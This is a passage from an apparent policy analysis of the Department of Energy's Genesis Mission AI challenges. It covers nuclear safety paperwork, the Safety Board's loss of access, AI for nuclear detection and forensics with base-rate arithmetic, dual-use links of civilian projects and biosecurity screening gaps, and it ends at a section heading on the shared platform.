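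Managers could also insert errors into practice plans to measure how many their staff catch. Testing the AI itself would take longer. By the same statistical rule that applies to samples of warhead parts, the plant would need to check about 3,000 plans without finding a serious mistake to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained one.

Even a perfect summary would not correct a bad record. If the second fan broke on Tuesday and nobody updated the maintenance database, the AI could apply every rule correctly and still produce a dangerous plan. Someone would have to inspect the fan to discover the error.

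### A safety board with one member

The Safety Board should have five members and needs three for a quorum. It has had only one, Patricia Lee, since Thomas Summers's term ended in October 2025, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that month that once the Board had gone a year without a quorum, which would happen by January 2026, it would in effect be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". DOE never had to follow the Board's formal recommendations either, but it did have to answer them publicly. On 12 November 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) was still criticising the White House for not nominating enough members. But the administration has not tried to close the Board, and it requested $45 million for it in fiscal year 2027, $3 million more than Congress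 provided the year before.

Lee and the Board's staff have continued to inspect and write reports, but with less access to information. In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly denied it access eight times in six months, and that its access problems were the worst in its history. NNSA stopped letting the staff listen to a regular call in which its sites discuss safety problems, and stopped sending them a weekly report on Y-12. It also approved permanent exemptions from the safety-analysis requirements for two existing or planned facilities at Pantex. The Board cannot judge whether the exemptions are justified, because NNSA refused to share the technical reviews behind them on the grounds that they were "intended strictly for internal purposes".

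NNSA says some of the material concerns decisions it has not yet made and some concerns facilities outside the authority of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. DOE officials have also blamed the Board's lack of a quorum for unanswered requests. In an April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, the Board replied that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on a quorum. The law entitles the Board to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it "considers necessary", so it is hard to see how NNSA can decide what the Board needs.

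In February 2026, the month DOE published the challenge, NNSA cut off the Board's electronic access to databases at the Nevada site. The restrictions were still in the news on 23 November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the Board's complaints. DOE wants to connect its AI tools to similar data on facilities and operations. If the Board cannot see that data, it cannot tell whether an AI-written plan matched the real state of the plant, even with a complete audit trail.

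By the summer, the Board had also stopped publicly posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information, according to Exchange Monitor.

### Rules that are changing at the same time

DOE is trying to cut safety paperwork by half, both by writing it faster and by requiring less of it. Under Project Velocity, which dates from an October 2025 memo, it is reviewing roughly 80 internal orders to speed up work on nuclear weapons, as Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reported. DOE has not made clear which orders it is reviewing.

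The laboratory directors support the review. Kim Budil of Livermore and Thom Mason of Los Alamos argued in January that DOE had written many rules in response to particular incidents and that these had become hard to remove, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform As Key*. They have a point, since a rule written after one accident may not suit other buildings, though the accident is also the best evidence for having the rule. An AI system could show reviewers which incident led to each requirement, so that they know what it was meant to prevent before they remove it.

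DOE's recent and proposed rule changes affect weapons plants in different ways. In January 2026 it proposed looser worker-safety rules to help a programme of pilot reactors, according to Nuclear News' *DOE looks to streamline worker safety and health regs* (2026). The same month, National Public Radio reported that DOE had cut hundreds of pages of nuclear safety rules for the pilot reactors, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE rewrites nuclear safety rules under Trump White House, NPR reports* (2026). In May DOE added expiry dates to many other regulations, but the department's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) leaves out the core nuclear safety rules, including the one that requires a documented safety analysis, partly because DOE's accident insurance system depends on them.

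Other changes do affect the weapons plants. In January Wright approved a revision of the rule that protects workers from radiation. The Board has asked for a related memo whose title refers to eliminating the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle, which makes employers reduce radiation doses even when they are already below the legal limit. DOE has also stopped using its established system for letting its own experts and the Board comment on draft orders, and work on a new order about safety analyses has stalled.

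The change most relevant to AI came in December 2024, before Trump returned to office, when DOE removed the requirements for safety software from its main order on quality assurance. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board warned DOE the following month that this could make safety controls less reliable. General quality rules still apply, but DOE dropped the software requirements just over a year before proposing that software should write safety analyses. The tests DOE promises in the Genesis challenge could fill some of the gap if DOE makes them mandatory.

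The changing rules will also make it harder to judge whether the AI works. If paperwork takes half as long in 2028, the Department of Energy will need to separate the hours saved by AI from those saved by dropping a requirement. New procedures can save a lot of time. The department revised its approval process for pilot reactors in 2025, and by May 2026 three of the 11 projects had final safety analyses.

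### What human oversight would have to include

Tri-Valley CAREs, the group that monitors Livermore, fears that AI will speed up safety reviews without anyone understanding the real conditions in a building. An AI tool could miss a hazard, rely on an outdated record, summarise a requirement wrongly or sound too certain. The group says a bad summary that would only be annoying in an office could determine what protection workers get in a nuclear facility, or whether a job goes ahead. It also worries that managers will use the time saved to schedule more work than the staff, equipment and waste systems can handle.

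Human planners also use outdated records and misread requirements, so AI would not necessarily do worse, but DOE should compare the two before relying on the AI. The concern about workload is harder to answer, because DOE says it wants "faster delivery of manufactured components". Los Alamos, for example, is under pressure to make many more plutonium pits in a building that has had four preventable glovebox fires in about three years.

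Tri-Valley CAREs is also concerned about secrecy. Residents near Livermore now learn about risks from environmental documents, safety analyses and public meetings. If more of the reasoning relies on classified datasets and contractors' software, residents may have less to examine. The group wants DOE to reveal whether Genesis will require changes to the safety basis of any Livermore facility. Ziomek, a Livermore resident whose letter the group republished, asks for an independent safety review of every high-risk decision.

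DOE and Livermore agree that people must stay in charge. DOE says its tools will "support expert oversight" and maintain "rigorous safety standards". Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Big Ideas Lab explores how the Genesis Mission aims to accelerate scientific* quotes Lori Diachin, a senior computing manager at Livermore, as saying in a podcast that "you can't necessarily trust what's coming out of an AI model" and that "the buck has to stop with the human". The laboratory directors have also been fairly cautious about where to use AI in safety work. Tri-Valley CAREs' *DOE moving forward with Project Velocity* acknowledges that the directors suggested AI-assisted analysis where the hazards are low enough. DOE, however, says its challenge is for high-hazard facilities.

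These commitments establish who is responsible, but not how much time that person will have or whether they will see anything besides the AI's summary. Tri-Valley CAREs wants clear standards for when staff may use AI, independent testing, a record of uncertainty, and accountability when an AI recommendation is wrong. These requests are reasonable, and most would cost little compared with an accident. DOE could begin by using the tools on low-hazard jobs, publishing their error rates where secrecy allows, and giving the Safety Board's staff access to the audit logs and the plant data behind them.

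## Detecting nuclear threats and tracing nuclear material

Three of the eight NNSA challenges deal with nuclear material held by others. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants AI to help emergency teams respond to a nuclear or radiological threat, analysts notice signs of a secret weapons programme or smuggling, and scientists work out where seized material or bomb debris came from. Real cases are very rare, so a tool can have high overall accuracy even if many of its alerts are false.

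### Responding to a nuclear emergency

The scientists and technical experts of NNSA's Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST) look for dangerous radioactive material, assess what they find and support the agencies in charge. Much of the work is routine. In the summer of 2026, NEST monitored large public events from the air and in the crowds, including World Cup events in 11 American cities, according to NNSA's *NEST* (2026). The team also prepares for accidents. NNSA (2025) reported that more than 3,000 people took part in a Michigan exercise simulating an accident at a nuclear power plant.

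DOE says NEST relies on manual review and "static AI models" that don't adapt well enough to new data. If a detector outside a stadium picks up gamma rays, for example, someone has to work out whether they come from a patient who has just had a medical scan or from something dangerous, read any intelligence about threats to the event, and estimate where the wind would carry a radioactive release. DOE wants one AI system to combine the sensor readings, simulations and intelligence reports, model how the situation might develop, and estimate each risk with its uncertainty. DOE expects this to cut the time from detection to response "from days to hours".

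Some of the delay occurs because NNSA's software for assessing radiation after an incident cannot exchange data with other programs that emergency teams use, so analysts transfer the data by hand. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, NNSA is moving the software to the cloud as part of a $28.4 million project that began in December 2025, two months before DOE published the challenges. The fund pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. Connecting these programs does not require a breakthrough in AI, and DOE's system would probably need them connected anyway.

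DOE asks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, as well as human approval. But DOE also wants the system to learn continuously, so its behavior may change after testing. NNSA could run the same practice emergencies after every update and return to the previous version if the results got worse.

A detection system that learns in the field can adjust to changes in background radiation, which varies from place to place and rises when rain brings natural radioactive particles to the ground. These changes can cause false alarms. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) describes software that relearns the normal background every ten minutes. After being trained on data from Washington, D.C., the software was run on data from rural New Mexico. It raised many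 false alarms at first, but these subsided after one update, while an older version that could not adapt kept raising them.

### Watching for signs of proliferation

International monitoring of nuclear material depends heavily on checking what countries declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, sends inspectors to nuclear sites and reviews footage from cameras there. The agency reported that in 2024 it applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

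The United States also monitors foreign weapons programmes independently of any treaty, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. NNSA's specialists help control exports and plan to review roughly 10,000 licence applications in fiscal year 2027.

DOE argues that manual analysis cannot keep up with the data, especially as more countries want nuclear power. Its proliferation challenge proposes AI models that would search satellite images, sensor readings, public information and government records together. For example, a satellite image might show a new building beside a research reactor, while trade records show a nearby company ordering unusual pumps. Each could be innocent, but an analyst might want to see them together. The AI would put such findings into "analyst-ready evidence packages" with confidence scores. DOE also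 asks for continuous testing, red-teaming, and rules for sharing data between classified and unclassified networks.

AI is already saving time on a narrower task, reviewing surveillance video from nuclear sites. For inspectors at Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, a new tool cuts the number of events to review manually by 98%, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). Researchers from the centre and elsewhere have also published work on training such models interactively (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance*, 2026).

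The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but this is harder to demonstrate than the time saved. The statistical rule for samples of warhead parts also applies here. If inspectors checked 300 of the 9,800 discarded events at random and found nothing important, the discarded events could still include dozens that mattered. Adding staged footage of someone moving material without permission would be a better test, because inspectors would know what the tool should find.

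The IAEA has considered using AI in its own inspections and held a workshop on the subject in Vienna in January 2025 (IAEA, *Emerging Technologies Workshop*). But software cannot make up for a lack of access to nuclear sites. By 3 September 2025, Iran had sent no accounting reports on any of its safeguarded facilities since the military attacks on them that summer, though inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in late August (IAEA, 2025). Satellite images can show damage or new construction, but they cannot replace weighing and measuring the uranium inside.

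### Ten real cases in a million records

Stanford researcher Herbert Lin told Scientific American that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", but that it cannot do this. A hypothetical search shows how harmful that belief could be.

Suppose analysts screen a million shipping records, ten of which are real smuggling cases. Their detector catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

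true alerts = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alerts = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

share of alerts that are real ≈ 10 / 10,010 ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alert in a thousand is real, so a flagged company is almost certainly innocent. An official who knew that the detector was "99% accurate" might assume the opposite. The detector is still useful because it reduces a million records to about 10,000 and keeps nearly all the real cases. The resulting list shows where to look, but it is far from being evidence against anyone on it.

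The odds improve if developers reduce the rate of false alerts or investigators narrow the search before using the detector.

| Invented search, with ten real cases | Records searched | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrongly flags 1% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Detector wrongly flags 1%, after a tip narrows the search | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

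In this example, a good tip helps more than cutting the detector's false alert rate a hundredfold. NNSA's experience with smuggling also suggests that investigative leads matter. The Department of Energy says most seizures of nuclear and radioactive material come from targeted operations and police investigations away from official border crossings. That may partly reflect where police choose to look, but it is a good reason to use AI alongside investigations instead of relying on it to find suspects in everyone's records.

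Radiation detectors have a similar problem with rare events. Jones and colleagues give one false alarm every eight hours as an example of a workable rate, or about 3.5 false alarms per 100,000 seconds. If NEST ran ten such detectors in each of the 11 World Cup cities for eight hours, it would expect about 110 false alarms, quite possibly with no real threats. Teams can cope with this because someone can walk over and take another reading, which is not possible for an analyst who is suspicious of a building in a hostile country.

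### What analysts and confidence scores can fix

Human review can remove most of the false alerts, but it takes a lot of work. If each of the 10,010 alerts took 15 minutes to check, analysts would need about 2,500 hours. If a new batch of records arrived every week, the work would require more than 60 full-time analysts. If they correctly dismissed 99% of the false alerts and recognised nine of the ten real cases, they would be left with nine real cases among about 100 false ones.

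Analysts who see 999 false alerts for every real one may also start to dismiss alerts too quickly, which can be just as dangerous as trusting AI without question. Reviewing alerts also won't reveal cases the detector never flagged. To find those, analysts would have to examine some unflagged records, preferably ones they had independent reasons to suspect.

Confidence scores can help analysts decide which alerts to read first, but they can be badly wrong as probabilities. If developers test the detector on equal numbers of smuggling cases and harmless shipments, 99% of its alerts will be real, and they might reasonably label an alert "99% likely". In the search of a million records, an alert from the same detector has a 0.1% chance of being real. Developers could correct the score if they knew how common smuggling was, but nobody knows how many smugglers have escaped notice.

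The evidence packages could make a weak alert look stronger than it is. Software that gathers facts to explain why it flagged a company may leave out facts that point to an innocent explanation. DOE could reduce this risk by requiring each package to include the best innocent explanation and how often similar alerts have proved correct.

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. The report grew out of a worry that keeping a "human in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons may be necessary but not enough, because AI and other technologies can make the information people depend on less reliable. The researchers also warn that people who overuse AI tools may lose the skill to do the work themselves. Analysts using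 DOE's systems therefore need access to the original images and measurements, and enough practice to interpret them without help.

### Tracing material to its source

When police seize unknown nuclear material, a laboratory first identifies its type, such as highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so that officials can assess the threat. Scientists then use methods such as mass spectrometry and electron microscopy to look for clues to its origin, as *Basic characterization of highly enriched uranium by gamma spectrometry* explains. They can also compare the material with known samples, which NNSA is collecting in a National Nuclear Materials Archive. After a nuclear explosion, teams would gather debris from the ground, and American weapons experts would try to work out the bomb's design.

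DOE wants AI to speed up this work, which it says has "multi-day bottlenecks" in processing samples and reporting results. The software would combine images of a sample with measurements of its radiation to infer which processes could have produced it. Portable versions would help teams sort samples at the scene. DOE's precautions include reference libraries of material whose origin is known, estimates of uncertainty, expert oversight, and a record of everyone who has handled each sample.

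Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested AI for identifying radioactive isotopes from their gamma rays. Each isotope's gamma rays have characteristic energies, which appear as peaks on a graph called a spectrum. The peaks can overlap, so working out which isotopes are present takes skill. Emmons, Truax and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP*, trained several models on about 1,600 real spectra to identify 65 isotopes. They compared the models with standard commercial software on 123 separate spectra.

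| Result on the 123 spectra | Best AI model | Standard software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the isotopes present that it found (recall) | 92% | 97% |
| Share of its identifications that were right (precision) | 92% | 68% |
| F1 score, which combines the two | 0.92 | 0.80 |

For every 1,000 isotopes present, the AI would find about 920 and wrongly report 80 others. The standard software would find about 970 but wrongly report more than 450. The AI makes fewer errors overall, but it misses more isotopes, and a missed isotope could be the clue an investigator needs. It would make sense to run both programs and have an analyst examine the spectrum wherever they disagree.

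Emmons and colleagues also used a method called SHAP to check how the models reached their answers. SHAP estimates how much each peak contributed to an identification. For example, a model was more likely to report niobium-97 when it also detected zirconium-97, which decays into it. Physicists would reason the same way. An expert can check an explanation like this against known physics, which makes it more useful than a confidence score alone.

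The models worked from peaks that human analysts had already reviewed and fitted, so this result does not show that AI can remove that step. The models also did worse on isotopes that were rare in their training data. This matters because DOE wants AI to work in "novel environments", where there may be few earlier examples.

The shortage of examples is even worse for secret nuclear tests. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes models that estimate the energy of very small tests, including those of less than one ton of TNT, from their radioactive debris. The paper relies on 66 million simulated spectra for lack of experimental data. This approach could eventually help settle disputes such as the one over whether China has carried out small tests, if inspectors could get debris to measure. So far, the paper shows only that the method works on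 simulated explosions.

Image software must also work under changing conditions. *Model editing for distribution shifts in uranium oxide morphological analysis* (2024) deals with adapting models that analyze the shape and texture of uranium oxide to data unlike their training examples. DOE's reference libraries would help, provided they cover a wide range of conditions.

A library can also lead to wrong answers if it lacks the true source. If it holds samples from 20 places and the seized material comes from a twenty-first, software that must choose among the 20 will name one of them, perhaps with high confidence, because the others match even less well. The software should therefore be able to report that none of the sources match. Developers can test this by removing all of one source's samples from the library and checking whether the software reports no match for them.

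### Deterrence by attribution

The Department of Energy (DOE) sees forensics as a way to prevent attacks as well as investigate them. A terrorist group may have no territory to retaliate against, but it would probably need nuclear material from a country that could be retaliated against. If that country's leaders expect American scientists to trace the material, they have a strong reason to guard it and not give any away. DOE calls this deterrence by attribution. It also refers to deterrence by denial, which means persuading an enemy that an attack would fail. Better emergency response contributes to denial, and DOE may mean this when it says that putting AI into "critical decision loops" would strengthen deterrence.

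This is a reasonable argument for accurate forensics but a weaker one for very fast forensics, because a government that expects the United States to identify it in two weeks has almost as much to fear as one that expects it in two days. Speed is more valuable for public safety, since another attack could follow. If debris shows what kind of device exploded, NEST knows better what to look for in other cities.

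DOE claims that scientists can "positively" determine where nuclear material came from. Even if they always could, they would not necessarily know who was responsible. Thieves might have taken the material, or a corrupt official might have sold it without the government's knowledge. NNSA says its forensic work discourages states from helping terrorists "either wittingly or unwittingly". Holding a careless government responsible may encourage better security, but few people would think carelessness justifies the same response as a deliberate attack. Officials would need intelligence and police work as well as a laboratory result to tell the two apart.

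Lin's warning matters most after a nuclear attack. Analysts who screen shipping records will soon learn that most alerts are false, but a president might see a single AI-assisted finding, from a system that had never been used after a real attack, while the public demanded retaliation. A confidence score of 95% would be very hard to ignore, and nobody would have a record of similar cases to check it against. A second team should analyse the original measurements without seeing the AI's answer, and the president should also hear the next most likely explanation.

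NNSA's spending plans put more emphasis on response and attribution and less on stopping smugglers abroad. The Department of Energy's figures are for NNSA's existing programmes, not Genesis.

| Programme | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Emergency Support Team | $268 million | $321 million |
| Nuclear forensics operations | $63 million | $83 million |
| Nuclear forensics research | $38 million | $30 million |
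| Research on detecting proliferation | $300 million | $296 million |
| Detecting and deterring smuggling abroad | $181 million | $136 million |

DOE says the counter-smuggling programme can operate with less money in 2027 because Congress gave it more than DOE had requested in 2026. The cut to forensics research is harder to reconcile with the Genesis challenge, because NNSA would spend less on research that improves its forensic tools. DOE attributes that cut to other priorities.

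### Whether this is weapons work

None of the three challenges would produce a new US warhead or keep an old one working. Countries without nuclear weapons also need to find stolen material and respond to reactor accidents, and the European video tool serves inspectors whose job is to keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Congress pays for most of this work through a separate nonproliferation budget of about $2.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, less than an eighth of the weapons budget.

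The separation of nuclear detection and forensics from military work is far from complete. Forensics depends on people who know how to design bombs, and DOE says the forensic challenge would draw on NNSA's archives of nuclear tests. DOE also says NNSA's proliferation research supports "warfighting, intelligence, and nonproliferation missions". A system that finds a secret weapons plant could help diplomats arrange an inspection or help the military choose a target.

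The three challenges are best described as nuclear security work that also supports American deterrence, and calling them weapons development stretches the term. The same nonproliferation budget contains a much clearer transfer to weapons work. NNSA plans to cancel a surplus plutonium disposal project at Savannah River and give its equipment, including gloveboxes, to the plant that will make new pits.

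## Civilian challenges with military uses

Nuclear detection and forensics overlap with weapons work. Bahrad Sokhansanj argued in Scientific American that the civilian challenges are also closer to national security than they look. His economic and political argument is that the United States wants to win at AI and depend less on other countries for minerals and manufactured goods, and that scientific leadership has brought it influence since the Second World War. This is true, but by that standard almost any useful research is relevant to national security, including research on cheaper wheat. His technical argument, which is easier to check, is that much of the science the Department of Energy (DOE) wants to speed up is dual use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications.

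### Four challenges, and a comparison

| Challenge | What DOE says it is for | Connection with weapons work | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy | Reliable electricity for the grid | NNSA uses laser fusion to study nuclear explosions | Strong for laser fusion, weak for magnetic fusion |
| Particle accelerators | Discoveries in physics, energy, computing and medicine | Los Alamos uses accelerators to X-ray mock warhead parts | Strong |
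| Functional materials | Batteries, energy systems and structural materials | NNSA wants a similar AI method for warhead materials | Moderate |
| Microelectronics | Chips for AI, power equipment and 6G networks | DOE mentions "national security applications" without naming any | Moderate |
| Buildings | Cheaper homes and lower energy bills | None beyond the fact that armed forces use buildings | Very weak |

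For fusion, DOE plans software that combines digital twins and surrogate models so that engineers can test a whole plant's design before building it. DOE's description of this challenge does not mention weapons. Some fusion methods are closer to weapons research than others. Many fusion researchers use magnets to hold a thin, hot gas in place, which has little in common with a warhead. Others use lasers to crush a capsule of fuel, as NNSA does for its weapons research at the National Ignition Facility (NIF).

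Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) presents fusion ignition as useful for both stockpile stewardship and laser fusion energy. A University of Rochester project called "Autonomous Implosion Design and Experimental Co-piloting" won a Genesis award, according to the Laboratory for Laser Energetics' *LLE selected for DOE Genesis Mission award to advance AI-driven fusion research*. Judging by its title, the project closely matches what NNSA wants from its own challenge on experiments.

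Weapons research also benefits industry. Livermore has agreed to work with Inertia, a commercial fusion company, on lasers and on designing and manufacturing fuel targets, according to the American Nuclear Society's *LLNL and Inertia sign R&D partnership agreements*. Inertia will start from the kind of target used at NIF.

The accelerator challenge aims to make research machines easier to run. AI would predict when a small disturbance is about to spoil the beam, and a digital twin would reduce the time operators spend on tuning. DOE does not mention security here either, but Los Alamos has the same problem at DARHT, its X-ray facility for mock implosions, where researchers are already developing AI to tune the beams. The civilian methods should still work there, but researchers would have to adapt any software, because DARHT fires a few short, intense pulses while many research accelerators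 run for hours.

DOE's goal for materials is "inverse design", in which scientists specify the properties they want and AI finds a material that has them. This would use much the same loop of prediction and testing that NNSA wants for warhead materials. Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, writes that the laboratory is shortening the path from discovery to manufacture to supply "mission-required components that can be rapidly certified". The method transfers better than the data, since a model trained on battery materials would probably predict plutonium's behavior poorly.

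The Department of Energy refers to security most explicitly in the microelectronics challenge, where it uses the phrase "national security" twice. Warheads need electronics to arm and fire them, but most of the challenge's text is about competing with foreign chipmakers.

DOE's wording is a poor guide to how much a challenge could help weapons designers. DOE mentions national security in the materials and microelectronics challenges, where the link to warheads is fairly general, but not in the fusion and accelerator challenges, where the link is specific and well documented.

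Water prediction has nearly as weak a link to military use as buildings do. One project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory would forecast river flow and temperature to help run hydropower and other power stations in the Tennessee Valley. Better models of the atmosphere would also help predict where fallout drifts, but that connection is too remote to make river forecasts military research. Sokhansanj's claim is well supported for fusion and accelerators and reasonably well supported for materials and chips. It is wrong for buildings and water, unless "national security" covers everything that is good for the country.

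### Livermore's ten projects

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory does civilian science but exists mainly for weapons research. In July 2026, DOE chose it to lead 10 Phase I projects, which are nine-month trials, and to join 19 others, according to the laboratory's *AI at LLNL*. Tri-Valley CAREs points out that roughly 89% of the laboratory's requested 2027 budget is for weapons activities, and concludes that "it naturally follows" that its AI work is also mostly related to nuclear weapons.

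The percentage is correct. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table*.

| DOE funding for Livermore | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons activities | $2,295 million | $2,836 million |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | $251 million | $283 million |
| Office of Science | $51 million | $38 million |
| Everything else | $49 million | $45 million |
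| Total | $2,646 million | $3,203 million |

The weapons share would rise from 86.7% to 88.6%. It includes about $620 million for facility operations and repairs, site security, computer networks and cybersecurity, some of which civilian researchers presumably need too. It also includes $579 million for laser fusion, 32 times the $18 million Livermore would receive for fusion energy science. DOE counts all of this laser fusion money as weapons spending, although some results may eventually help build power stations.

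Tri-Valley CAREs is probably right about Livermore's AI work as a whole. The laboratory describes AI as supporting its NNSA mission, including "strategic deterrence" and "stockpile modernization". But the budget share is a poor guide to the ten Genesis projects, because their money probably comes from elsewhere. Six parts of DOE other than NNSA issued the call for proposals, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). According to an AI-generated summary of DOE's webinar on the call, which MIT (2026) posted, reviewers also had to consider each project's relevance to the mission of the DOE office concerned.

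The projects are small by Livermore's standards. A Phase I team receives between $500,000 and $750,000, according to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). All ten would cost at most $7.5 million, and partners will probably receive some of that. This maximum is about 0.2% of the laboratory's requested budget and about 20% of the $38 million requested for Office of Science research at Livermore.

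DanvilleSanRamon's *Livermore lab leading 10 projects under AI-focused Genesis Mission* (2026) lists the ten projects. The closest to weapons research is probably one to improve the 3D printing of fusion targets. Another would study how programs perform on supercomputers by examining them in compiled form, and its methods could be as useful for a weapons code as for a climate model. Tri-Valley CAREs mentions these two and five others, and says several of the areas overlap with facilities and technical skills that support Livermore's weapons mission. It leaves out the three on cosmology, clouds and turbulence, and metal-containing proteins.

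Those three are hard to explain as weapons work. DOE also wants to cut its funding for biological and environmental research at Livermore from $29 million to $6 million, so the projects on clouds and proteins may help keep some civilian science going there.

Livermore's Genesis work also includes Aires Tide, which is separate from the ten projects awarded in July and has the clearest connection to weapons. It is an NNSA demonstration of new ways to design flight-test vehicles, and the laboratory describes it as "an early example" of the mission in practice. Livermore is working on it with Sandia, Los Alamos and the Kansas City plant that makes non-nuclear warhead parts.

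### What shared staff and machines prove

Tri-Valley CAREs argues that even basic science projects may strengthen the staff, facilities, models and computers that Livermore uses for weapons. This is very plausible. Brian Spears, who led the team that forecast NIF's first ignition, is the technical director of Genesis, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), though his deputy, Rick Stevens, comes from Argonne, which is not a weapons laboratory. If a civilian project teaches Spears's colleagues a better way to combine simulations with experiments, they can apply it when they return to weapons research.

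Shared people and equipment show that a project could help the weapons programme, but not that DOE is funding it for that reason. Better evidence of DOE's reasons would be who set the project's requirements, who will receive the results, and whether the project would still be worth the money if the weapons programme gained nothing.

The fusion target project would probably pass that last test. Designs for laser power plants often assume about ten shots a second, which would use 864,000 targets a day. NIF can run only a couple of dozen ignition experiments a year. A power company would need fast, cheap, reliable target production far more than NNSA does, although NNSA could also use the better targets.

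Tri-Valley CAREs wants DOE and Livermore to disclose each project's scope, funding, location and partners, and its connections to classified or weapons programmes. The connections would be the most useful to disclose. Even a yes-or-no answer for each project would be more informative than the laboratory's overall budget, and DOE and Livermore should be able to give that answer without revealing secrets for projects that come from a public call.

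An obvious reply to Sokhansanj is that nearly all physical science has military uses. Weather forecasts help bombers, and better batteries help submarines. Herbert Lin's point that computers "can be applied to everything" in weapons supports this reply, because military usefulness cannot distinguish a weapons programme from other programmes if they all have it. Similarly, DOE says the NNSA challenge on experiments could help drug companies, but that does not make it a pharmaceutical programme.

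This reply is right about what dual use can prove. The weapons laboratories also lead only a small share of the civilian awards. Livermore leads ten. Los Alamos leads seven, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission funding awarded to seven Los Alamos projects* (2026), and Sandia leads six, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*. Together they lead 23 of the 278 projects DOE chose in July, or about 8%.

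But Genesis should make it easier to move research between civilian and military work. DOE expects every team to share its software, data, models and best practices across the mission. A weapons designer who wanted to reuse a university's model would normally have to find it and work out how to run it. Genesis is meant to remove much of that effort.

### When the results are dangerous

Sokhansanj also worries that faster science could reveal a way to make a biological weapon. DOE's biotechnology challenge has peaceful goals, including fuels, chemicals and healthier crops. In its call for proposals, DOE asks for AI that can predict how genetic differences affect the behaviour of microbes. Most of this knowledge will be harmless, but some of it could conceivably help someone make a microbe more dangerous.

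Biology therefore reverses the ranking in the table, because the civilian research that most helps NNSA is not necessarily the research that would do the most harm if it leaked. Accelerator research has strong links to American warheads, but it is of little use to a terrorist group without plutonium and a weapons laboratory. A biological recipe could be useful to a much smaller group.

Sokhansanj wants Genesis to fund both countermeasures and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity can stop a thief from copying a dangerous result, but it doesn't help if someone publishes the result or discovers it independently. Countermeasures such as vaccines and better detectors would still help in those cases, though they may take years to develop. Even 5% of the first $293 million call would have provided almost $15 million for this work. DOE would also need someone to decide which results are too dangerous to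 share, preferably before a team puts them on the common platform.

### Security checks and sharing rules

DOE's main check on the projects is a review of research, technology and economic security. Every Genesis award goes through it, according to MIT's webinar summary. In the general process DOE described in 2024, a central team works with the programme offices, NNSA and DOE's intelligence office, and first reviews the funding notice before publication.

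Applicants must disclose their foreign connections. Researchers do not have to be American citizens or permanent residents, but they need the legal right to do the work wherever they do it. Foreign institutions can join a team but cannot lead one, and the team must show that the foreign institution offers something no potential American partner could. These rules are a sensible way to check who might carry technology abroad, but they are less useful for catching dangerous discoveries that trustworthy Americans make by accident.

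The rules on results mostly encourage sharing. Phase I teams need a data management and sharing plan by the time of the award, and teams seeking the larger Phase II projects must submit one with their application. DOE also expects teams to put data and models on the Genesis platform where practical, so that other "appropriately authorized users" in the programme, though not necessarily the public, can find and reuse them.

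The call does require researchers who use synthetic DNA or RNA to buy it from suppliers that follow a federal framework for screening orders for dangerous sequences. But it exempts DOE's national laboratories from its administrative provisions, because they work under their own contracts. It also says those provisions may not apply to awards made as "other transactions", a flexible kind of agreement that DOE planned to use for this call. A project's DNA screening requirements may therefore depend on the terms of its own contract.

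Even strict screening starts only when someone orders the DNA. By then, an AI model's design for a harmful protein could already be on the platform, and other teams could have copied it without ordering anything.

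## The shared data and computing platform

Genesis teams will share their software, data and models through the American Science and Security Platform. By late 2026 the platform had an open side and a classified side. The open side is the American Science Cloud, which began serving Genesis research teams that summer. On the classified side, the weapons laboratories have their own supercomputers and a new cloud for nuclear secrets. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants both sides to use many of the same methods and tools.

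### The parts of the platform

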